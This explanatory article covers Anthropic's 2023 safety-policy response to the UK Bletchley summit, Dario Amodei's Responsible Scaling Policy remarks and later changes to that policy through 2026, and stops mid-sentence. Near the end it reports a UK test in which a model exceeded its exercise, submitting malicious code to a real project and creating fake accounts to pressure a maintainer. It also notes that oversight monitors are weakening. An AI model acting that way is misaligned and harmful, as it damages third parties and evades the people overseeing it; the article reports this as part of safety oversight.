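# Anthropic at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit: its safety policy response, Dario Amodei's remarks and the outside reviews

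## What the UK government asked of AI companies before the summit

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, answered a government request to describe its safety policies. At the summit, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is a set of rules Anthropic wrote for itself that make training and releasing stronger models conditional on safeguards. Outside reviewers compared Anthropic's answers with those of its competitors.

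Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form for companies that pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* gives the company's mission as building "reliable, interpretable, and steerable systems". In June 2023, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let UK officials examine their models for research and safety purposes, according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*. Before the summit, Anthropic also launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*.

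### Why the UK called a summit on "frontier AI"

Matt Clifford, who had prepared the summit as the prime minister's representative, explained the thinking to MPs six days after it ended, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment had so far produced more capable models, but nobody, including their developers, could predict what a given model would be able to do.

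Clifford also gave two reasons for not leaving the testing to the companies. He said private firms do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. OpenAI had also spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and Clifford thought competition would make such a delay much harder to repeat.

The government had published five objectives for the summit on 4 September. The third was to discuss "appropriate measures that individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety" (ministerial statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2023). The request to the companies falls under this objective.

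The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the guidance that accompanied the companies' answers, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition is relative to the best current models and sets no fixed size or test score, so a model can stop qualifying as better ones appear. Google DeepMind instead reserved the word "frontier" for the coming generation of models, and said that some of the government's questions concerned practices it was still developing for them. The companies' answers therefore included plans for models that did not yet exist.

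### The request and who received it

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, made the request in September 2023. Judging by Google DeepMind's reply, it was a letter with questions. Microsoft called it the "AI Safety Policies Request" and noted that many of its nine areas overlapped with promises the company had already made. Six of the nine areas come from the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies gave the White House in July 2023.

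Sources disagree on whether six or seven companies answered. The UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Newspapers repeated that number. Four days later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2023), a non-profit that works on AI risk, wrote that the request had gone to seven companies, including the start-up Inflection. Both counts were correct when published, because Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) is dated 30 October, three days after the others. Later government documents list all seven under 27 October, which is wrong only for Inflection.

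The nine areas, with the number of practices that the government's guidance sets out under each, are these:

| Area | What it means | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Deciding in advance which levels of risk call for which safeguards, and when to pause | 7 |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Testing models for dangerous abilities and other harms, partly by deliberately trying to make them misbehave (red teaming) | 4 |
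| Model reporting and information sharing | Telling governments, users and the public what a model is and what risks it carries | 3 |
| Security controls including securing model weights | Guarding against theft and sabotage, above all of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has a copy can run the model | 8 |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a way to report flaws they find | 3 |
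| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks and other means of recognising what an AI has produced | 3 |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Studying the dangers, building defences and sharing the results | 4 |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Spotting and stopping people who use a model to do harm | 6 |
| Data input controls and audits | Checking training data for material that could make a model dangerous, biased or leaky | 4 |

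### The guidance: 42 practices that bind nobody

The government gathered the 42 practices from companies, academics and civil society groups. Some were already in use, while others were only ideas. The government wrote that the document "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted" and that some of the measures might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable. It offered the document as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and as a guide to help readers of the company policies "better understand what good policy might look like".

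Those two purposes are slightly in tension. A company that leaves out a practice has broken no rule, but any reader can use the government's list to see what is missing.

One practice under responsible capability scaling is to "make preparations to pause development and/or deployment" in case a model reaches a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards are ready. A company that followed it would prepare to stop a training run or restrict access to a model already on the market. It would warn customers that this could happen and plan how to limit the disruption to them. It would also consider the risks of open-sourcing a model, or releasing it for anyone to download and alter, since no one can recall such a model and users may remove its safeguards. The government added that open models bring researchers large benefits, which may sometimes outweigh the risks.

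The usefulness of such a pause depends on the thresholds, which the government covered as a separate practice. It suggested tying each threshold to specific, testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed it. It also proposed lower buffer thresholds, so that a company would act before its model reached the level of real concern. The government conceded that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably.

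Under model evaluations, another practice is to let independent outsiders test models, especially before release. The government broke this down into eight points:

- The evaluators are independent and expert in the relevant subjects.
- The company makes sure that outside testing does not lead to the model leaking.
- They get enough time.
- They can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on data of their choosing.
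- They get versions without the safety mitigations.
- They get related models from the same family, and the company's internal metrics.
- They can study the other parts of the finished product, such as its content filters.
- They may publish and discuss what they find, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details.

A company could truthfully write that outside experts test its models and still satisfy only one or two of these points. The practices also vary greatly in importance. "Explore the use of AI output databases" counts as one of the 42, and so does all of external evaluation, so counting the practices a company meets can mislead.

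### The order of events

The dates matter for judging what Anthropic was responding to.

- **4 September 2023:** the government publishes the summit's objectives and opens formal talks with countries and AI companies.
- **September, day unknown:** Donelan sends the request.
- **19 September:** Anthropic publishes its RSP.
- **5 October:** Anthropic sends its answers to the government in a letter.
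- **27 October:** the government publishes the guidance, and Anthropic and five other companies publish their policies.
- **30 October:** Inflection's policy follows.
- **1 and 2 November:** the summit takes place.

Since the day of the request is unknown, it is also unclear whether Anthropic published the RSP before or after hearing from Donelan.

The junior minister Scully (2023) told Parliament on 9 November that the government had published its overview of safety practices and that the companies had responded with their own policies. But Anthropic's letter is dated 5 October, 22 days before the government published the guidance. Scully's account could still be right if Anthropic worked from a draft. The government says in the acknowledgements that it showed the document to the companies before publication, but it doesn't say when, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had a draft by 5 October.

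The companies' headings offer a faint clue to the wording of Donelan's letter. Google DeepMind and OpenAI (2023) both wrote about "priority research and investment on societal, safety, and security risks" and "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse". Neither phrase is a heading in the published guidance. Two companies are unlikely to have chosen the same wording by chance, so they probably copied it from the letter, which would mean the government reworded its list afterwards. Anthropic's headings follow the later wording almost exactly, so it either knew that wording by 5 October or relabelled its answers for its website. The UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023), a page on the summit's website, puts the label "red teaming" before "model evaluations", as Anthropic does, which fits relabelling but does not prove it.

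### What the summit produced

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit. On the first day, the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a shared statement on the opportunities and risks of AI. Clifford counted 28 signatories, including the United States and China, while Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, counted 29 by including the European Union. The declaration places "a particularly strong responsibility" on those who develop frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Anthropic did not sign the declaration because it is an agreement among countries. Clifford told MPs that it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations. The countries also backed a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

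The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models and researches their safety, on the second day of the summit. It grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million to spend over that financial year and the next. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it still works with the companies. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its partnership with the institute from testing to joint research.

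A third document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), also names Anthropic. It is the chair's statement of 2 November on a smaller session with the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The UK had not invited China to that session. The statement's opening paragraph lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

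The text is mildly worded. Governments and companies "have recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to "collaborate on testing the next generation" of models. They acknowledge that it is critical that the risks of new models be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". Developers have a "responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing" and to provide the technical means of reducing risks and fixing vulnerabilities. All participants share an "ambition" to "work collaboratively to put into practice the outcomes of the session". The companies' commitments go little further. Most of the remaining text concerns governments, which "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in their own testing.

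No company promises in this statement to hand over a model, to give testers a minimum amount of time, or to hold back a release if a test goes badly. The word "access" does not appear in it. The UK government described the agreement in firmer terms. In the chair's summary of the same day, it wrote that the companies had agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing", and it welcomed their commitments to allow the institute to test models before deployment. Clifford went further and told MPs that, under the statement, the companies "agree to provide access". The claim that Anthropic promised pre-release testing at Bletchley therefore relies more on these British accounts than on the joint text.

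Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the agreement was non-binding and that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although he believed they had entered into it in good faith. Contracts on model access with the three leading labs were still under negotiation. The UK was not asking for model weights, because it wanted to test each model in the form the public would get.

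Several participants at the summit argued that such voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Emran Mian, a senior official at Donelan's department, told the same committee that the government saw no need for an AI bill at that point, because it had no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. Fifteen months later, OpenAI, one of the ten companies, still called what it had agreed to at Bletchley "voluntary commitments" in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

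## What Anthropic's written response said, and what became of it

Most of Anthropic's nine answers run to three paragraphs or fewer. In three of the nine, on scaling, vulnerabilities and model cards, the company made promises about its future safety practice. In five others it mostly described what it was already doing, and in the ninth, on security, it linked to a blog post. Anthropic wrote its letter before the government published the guidance, so it did not necessarily reject the practices it left out.

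### Three promises

The government had asked for thresholds and preparations to pause. In its answer, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic summarised its RSP and committed to pausing scaling or delaying new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind.

The government wanted a public channel through which outsiders could report vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions). Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* instead covers a channel between AI developers, through which labs would tell each other about serious risks they had found and how to reduce them. Anthropic took the idea from cybersecurity, where firms, governments and researchers have an established way to disclose software flaws safely and patch them. Anthropic was piloting the channel with other labs, and it committed to "experimenting with and identifying such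 processes" and to sharing what it learned.

That covers part of the request, since sharing information about vulnerabilities was one of the government's three practices. But Anthropic did not say in this answer where a researcher who found a jailbreak should send it. It also named no partner or date, so outsiders have little to check the promise against.

The promise on model cards is much easier to check. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, Anthropic wrote that it "will be releasing model cards as part of all future model releases". It described a model card as a document on a model's intended purpose, limitations, training data and performance. The section is a single paragraph and covers only what happens at release. The government also wanted companies to tell the authorities about a model before training began, explain why the training run was safe enough, send updates while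 it ran, and report safety and security incidents, including near misses.

Anthropic still publishes such documents, now called "system cards". *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reviews the one for the models of November 2026. The card covers biological threats, cyberattacks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and it includes a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an outside evaluator. This goes well beyond the 2023 description, though one card can't show that Anthropic kept its word for every model between 2023 and November 2026.

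### Research, misuse and security

The government asked companies to study the risks of AI, build defences against them, work with outside researchers and publish the results. It added that companies should not withhold access from researchers they expect to be critical. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* described a programme that gives safety and social-impact researchers access to Claude. The company had done this "in select cases" since 2022, before Claude was on sale. It also listed six internal teams that work on such risks, and said a former UK government official led its testing for the most severe threats. It did not give the number of researchers, the budget or the criteria for access, so readers cannot tell how large the programme was or whether critics could take part.

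On misuse, the government listed filters, restrictions on suspicious users, identity checks and the ability to withdraw a model quickly. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes how the company enforces its Acceptable Use Policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude. A dedicated team applies the policy. The company tracks users who break the rules, and certain thresholds trigger automated actions. People review the difficult cases and regularly audit the classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic also said it would inform governments or other labs if it saw sufficiently serious violations "on other platforms".

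This plausibly describes a working system, but Anthropic gave no figures, although the government had suggested that companies report how many users they ban and how often their filters block a request. Anthropic also did not say whether it could withdraw a model in an emergency, or how long that would take.

The security answer is the least detailed. The government had set out eight security practices, more than in any other area, from staff screening to plans for responding to an attack. Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* consists of a few sentences on the importance of the subject and a link to *Frontier Model Security* (2023), a blog post of 25 July that the company had written before the government made its request.

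The main proposal in that post is two-party control, which Anthropic compared to a vault that opens only with two keys held by two people. Under this system, no employee has permanent access to critical systems. To get temporary access, an employee must ask a colleague and give a business reason. This prevents a dishonest employee, or a thief with one employee's password, from reaching the model weights alone. Anthropic wanted two-party control for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and argued that even small labs had the resources for it.

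The post also recommends two existing standards for secure software development. Together, they create a chain of custody that lets anyone trace a deployed model back to the company that built it.

In July, Anthropic wrote that it was "in the process of implementing" these measures. In October, it gave the UK government a link to that post without saying how far the work had come. The post addresses insider threats and the software supply chain but does not discuss staff screening or incident response.

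### The data answer

The ninth area concerned the data that companies use to train their models. The government asked them to audit it before training and look for information on making weapons, private details, biased or false content, and abuse. It also asked them to remove what was harmful and let outsiders inspect the data.

Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* is about how long the company keeps its customers' records:

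| What Anthropic kept in 2023 | For how long |
|---|---|
| Business customers' prompts and Claude's replies | 30 days, unless agreed otherwise |
| Business prompts that may break the use policy | 90 days |
| Consumers' and testers' prompts and Claude's replies | 90 days, unless requested otherwise |
| Consumers' and testers' prompts that the safety classifiers flag | Up to 2 years |
| The classifiers' scores | 7 years |
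| Data that users send in with feedback or bug reports | 10 years |

A reader can't tell from these periods whether Anthropic had searched Claude's training data for, say, instructions for growing a pathogen. The two subjects overlap only because customers' conversations are one possible source of training data. Anthropic said it would not train on business customers' conversations without their permission. It made the same promise for consumers, except that it could use flagged conversations to improve its enforcement, including by training models for its safety team.

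The retention periods would have been a reasonable answer to a different request, made under misuse, in which the government asked companies to decide how long to keep usage logs. It asked because investigators of a serious case may need records from several months back, while long storage harms privacy. Anthropic's scheme balances the two by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping suspicious ones longer.

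No public document establishes why Anthropic answered this way. The simplest explanation is that it misread "data input", which can mean what a company feeds into a model during training or what a user types into it. Anthropic wrote its letter before the guidance came out, but the government had shown the guidance to the companies before publishing it, and Anthropic put its answer online the day the guidance was published, so it had some chance to correct a misreading. It may also have preferred not to discuss its training data, which the government recognised as commercially sensitive.

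### From no standard to a watermark

The government suggested research into ways of recognising AI-generated material, watermarks that survive editing, and databases of what models had produced. In 2023 Claude produced only text, the hardest kind of material to identify. Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material* offered no watermark. Anthropic noted that no industry standard existed for labelling AI text, and asked governments, industry, academics and civil society to develop one together. It called watermarking text below a certain length "possibly intractable". In the meantime it relied on its use policy, which banned customers from passing off Claude's output as human work. Much of the rest of the answer is about disinformation, a related but separate problem.

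Anthropic changed course in August 2026. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model writes one word at a time and has several candidates at each step. If the sentence so far is "The weather today was cold and", then "overcast" and "grey" would both do, and normally a random number decides between them. With the watermark on, the choice depends on a secret key and the few words that come before. The text looks the same to a reader, but someone who holds the key can check whether the words are the ones Claude would have chosen with that key. If they are, Claude probably wrote or helped write the text.

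The government's guidance had outlined a cruder technique that makes the model more likely to use certain words. Claude's watermark doesn't make any word more likely and changes only where the randomness comes from. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, so the basic idea already existed when the company wrote to the UK government.

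Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content, and Anthropic says it added the watermark to comply. It had signed the accompanying code of practice in July, along with about 190 others. It applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. EU law has therefore given British users something close to what their own government suggested in 2023. Not every company moved equally fast to mark text under the rules. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI was concentrating on images and audio.

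Anthropic's 2023 doubt has held up. The watermark works poorly on short passages, which contain too few word choices to form a pattern, and on code and factual text, where often only one word is right. Light editing probably leaves it in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

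Providers had until 2 December to make older models comply, according to Axios. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with the text watermark, going back to Claude Opus 3. The watermark may fail on six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. The detector is so far open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, the police, news media and fact-checkers, and to some businesses that need it for their own compliance.

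### Who has tested Claude

The government's guidance set out eight points on good outside testing. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* named two outside testers. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had examined the company's models for dangerous abilities such as acquiring resources, copying themselves and becoming hard to shut down. Stanford University's HELM project had run its benchmarks, or standard tests, on them. Anthropic had also hired an unnamed third party to look for misuse relevant to national security.

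Anthropic did not say how long any of them had, which versions they received or what they found. It did acknowledge the field's limits and referred to its own article on how hard it is to build reliable evaluations. Anthropic mentioned no testing by a government in this answer, but it did argue for more funding for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology so that the agency could play a larger part in testing.

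Government testing began soon afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and later that year tested an upgraded version together with its American counterpart. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the deep access that testers from the two governments had by September 2025. They got models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences. They also got the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and direct access to the classifiers' scores. This meets at least two points on the government's list, access to unprotected versions and the chance to study the other parts of the product, neither of which Anthropic had mentioned in 2023.

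The relationship became harder in 2026. In April, AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview and called it a step up from earlier models in cyber ability. Three months later, AISI tested a successor, Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Both organisations published investigations on 23 October.

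A dispute over access arose between the incident and those investigations. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the outlet had not independently verified this, but the British government did not deny it. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro, for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The spokesperson added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before.

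Anthropic gave no public reason at the time and did not reply to ITPro before publication. The nearest thing to a company statement is in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which reports that Anthropic said it was working to expand access to Mythos 5.1, then available only to selected American organisations.

That restriction does not fully explain why AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. As Ticong pointed out, Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organisations, and AISI was still allowed to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which began testing Mythos 5 that same month, had no access to Mythos 5.1 either, according to The Next Web. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued more broadly that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. The facts support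 his argument about voluntary cooperation. The joint statement of 2 November 2023 contained no promise of access, so Anthropic could withhold a model without breaking it.

On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI would miss a second Anthropic model and one from OpenAI. But the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said AISI would keep its access to models before release. His statement followed what Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, described as a White House hold, which suggests that at least part of the obstacle was in Washington. It is unclear whether the hold already applied to Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

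AISI did get to test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which AISI published on 2 December, describes a problem that access alone does not solve. Developers and testers often use one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's pre-deployment testing indicates that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

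## Dario Amodei's remarks and the scaling policy he presented

At Bletchley Park, Dario Amodei explained in person the policy that Anthropic had summarised for the government in writing. It is unclear in which session he spoke, or which others he attended. Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), posted on 5 November, mentions his remarks but not the day or session. Amodei referred to governments "such as those in this room", so officials were present. Anthropic took part in the 2 November session on safety testing, but that does not show he spoke there.

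### Why Amodei wanted frequent tests and a fixed rule

Amodei began by describing how AI systems had gone from barely writing a coherent sentence a few years earlier to passing medical exams by 2023. He attributed this to growth in the computing power available for AI, which he put at eightfold a year. He said this made overall improvement predictable, but nobody could say when a model would acquire a particular skill. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously sprout a rocket boost. Some of these skills are dangerous, such as the ability to build biological weapons.

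From this he concluded that a company must test its models often and have a procedure for responding when a test finds something dangerous. He did not spell out why the company should set that procedure beforehand, but the reason is that a company that has just paid for a powerful model has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result.

The argument depends on tests that can detect whether a model has the dangerous skill. Relying on such tests later proved to be one of the policy's main difficulties.

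### How the policy worked in 2023

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that had also tested Anthropic's models. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copied from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Amodei described four:

| Level | Models at this level | Safeguards |
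|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Little or no risk, such as a chess program | None named |
| ASL-2 | Many present-day risks, but no abilities that could lead to catastrophe; Claude in 2023 | Model cards, outside red teaming, strong security |
| ASL-3 | Practical help with catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Weights that non-state groups cannot steal and states can steal only with significant effort; a released model that never gives out the dangerous information |
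| ASL-4 | Near-human autonomy, or the world's main source of a serious global security threat | Unsettled; probably a detailed understanding of the model's inner workings, to support an "affirmative case" that it is safe |

If a model shows the dangerous abilities of any level, Anthropic promises not to release it or train more powerful models until that level's safeguards are in place.

Anthropic also promised to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Because a model could become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic designed the tests to give an early warning, with a safety buffer of about sixfold. If a model crossed the warning level just after one test, its effective compute would grow at most fourfold before the next, so it would still be within the buffer.

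Suppose Anthropic is training a new model and reaches a scheduled test. Biosecurity experts ask for help with making a pathogen, and the model gets them past obstacles that search engines and textbooks do not. Under the 2023 rules, this is what follows:

1. Anthropic treats the model as ASL-3, although the buffer means that it is probably still slightly below the level of real concern.
2. Anthropic pauses training unless it already has ASL-3 security. Otherwise a thief could copy the weights and strip out any restrictions.
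3. World experts in the field, working with AI engineers, attack the version meant for release. If they extract information that makes a weapon easier to build, Anthropic cannot release it.
4. Anthropic must also have defined ASL-4 by now, so that it knows where it would have to stop next.

If Anthropic discovered the ability only after release, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

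A strict reading of the rule could have stopped Anthropic for a long time. Amodei acknowledged that building a model that never gives out dangerous information, even when experts attack it, "will require research breakthroughs".

Amodei's remarks went further than the written response Anthropic had published less than a week earlier. In that response, Anthropic called ASL-4 "not yet defined as it is too far from present systems". Amodei gave two rough triggers for ASL-4 and a deadline for defining it. He also described the ASL-3 safeguards, which the written response left out. However, the written response defined ASL-3 more broadly, since it also included models with low-level autonomous abilities, while Amodei spoke only of CBRN weapons at that level.

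### Advice to other companies

Amodei offered three lessons to companies writing their own policies. The first was that executives should do much of the work. He had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the RSP for three months, written several drafts from scratch and devised the ASL system. One of his co-founders had spent half their time on the RSP. He thought this showed employees that the leadership took the policy seriously.

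Amodei also advised companies to make safety measures a requirement for products and research, so that missing a safety deadline delays the next model. At Anthropic, the security, red teaming and other safety teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

His last lesson was accountability. The RSP was a formal directive of Anthropic's board, and an officer already monitored compliance. Amodei promised a whistleblower policy before the company reached ASL-3. The board answered to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. Formally, the Trust can only elect and replace board members, eventually a majority of them, and a large enough majority of investors can change the arrangement. The Trust is therefore a check on who runs the company, but only a weak check on any single decision to train a model.

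### Did the policy legitimise the race?

Critics objected that a responsible scaling policy assumes scaling will continue. Anthropic had described capability levels it considered potentially catastrophic, then set the conditions under which it would go beyond them. The security planned for ASL-3 would not reliably keep out a determined state, so at least one government might obtain an ASL-3 model. Critics also feared the policy's effect on legislation, because industries that regulate themselves often prevent a law or supply a lenient template for one. The American public already favoured slowing AI down.

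Amodei said that scaling policies are "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want Anthropic's text copied into law, and called it a first attempt that was almost certainly imperfect. He hoped governments would take the best parts of several companies' policies and build testing and auditing regimes from them. In its written response, Anthropic had also argued that a company that cannot scale until it solves a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it, and that if other companies adopted the same rule, they would compete on safety in a "race to the top".

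Later events support both sides to some extent. According to Williams and Freund's analysis for the research centre GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. So the voluntary policies did not prevent legislation. But the laws mainly took from them a duty to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which is much weaker than an obligation to stop.

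Critics still make the wider complaint that Anthropic speeds up the race it wants to make safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) conceded that setting an example works best for a company that is ahead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example therefore draws others into two races, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the gains in safety do not justify the race towards superintelligence.

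### ASL-3 arrived, but ASL-4 stayed unfinished

In October 2024, after reviewing its first year of compliance, Anthropic reported a few lapses: one round of tests was three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It also extended the time between tests from three months to six. Anthropic admitted that it could not yet predict such buffers with confidence, so the safety margin in the 2023 scheme was partly a guess.

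Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established whether the model needed them. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to CBRN weapons and the company could no longer rule the danger out. This was stricter than Amodei's promise, which took effect only once a model showed the ability.

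The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop "universal jailbreaks", which work reliably, because building a weapon takes long and repeated help. It was less concerned about single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also offered rewards to people who reported universal jailbreaks.

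At Bletchley, Amodei said that an ASL-3 model "must never produce such information". In 2025, Anthropic wrote that "no classifier is perfect" and that its testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which it knew how to fix. By then the official standard was also lower than the one Amodei had announced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required only that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently. This is a more honest target, since no one can prove that a model will never fail.

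The security standard was also narrower than Amodei's remarks suggested. He had said that non-state groups would be unable to steal the weights and that states would need significant effort to do so. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded from the standard state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic widened the exemption for insiders in the month it released Opus 4. However, the security measures for Opus 4 included two-party authorisation, which the company had recommended in July 2023.

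Anthropic only half kept the promise on ASL-4. By May 2025 it had defined abilities that would call for ASL-4 safeguards, such as substantial help to a state's weapons programme, but it had not fully specified the safeguards. For CBRN weapons, it promised more information "in a future update" in Version 2.2. For models that dramatically speed up AI development, it stated only that, at a minimum, the weights must be protected against theft by states. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined". Amodei had said the company would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic could reply that it had never confirmed that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but the deadline was meant to have the next rule ready before the company needed it.

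Anthropic has a whistleblower policy, but it is hard to say whether it was on time. Version 2.2 provided for anonymous reports to the officer in charge of the RSP. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting violations and protecting staff from retaliation, which added more channels for reports. In that update, Anthropic did not say when the first version took effect.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the old pause promise

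Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do. Much of what it had promised to do alone, including protection against theft by states, is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards but stopped using safety levels to define what future models will need, because it had found fixed lists of safeguards "overly rigid".

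The promise to pause had changed before, as Williams and Freund show. The exceptions matter as much as the promise:

| Version | When Anthropic promised to stop | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Whenever it lacked the safeguards for a model's level | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | When a model in training needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place | A rival passing, or about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
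| 3.0 (2026) | When it has a highly capable model, a clear lead and no strong argument that the risk is contained; or when all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and its own are worse | No promise to stop if a rival is close behind and lacks strong safeguards |

In Version 3.0, "highly capable" refers to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In the first case, Anthropic will delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so significant leads may be uncommon. The new promise is weakest in a close race with a careless competitor, when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

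Anthropic's main reason is a problem of collective action. If it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic gave further reasons in the announcement:

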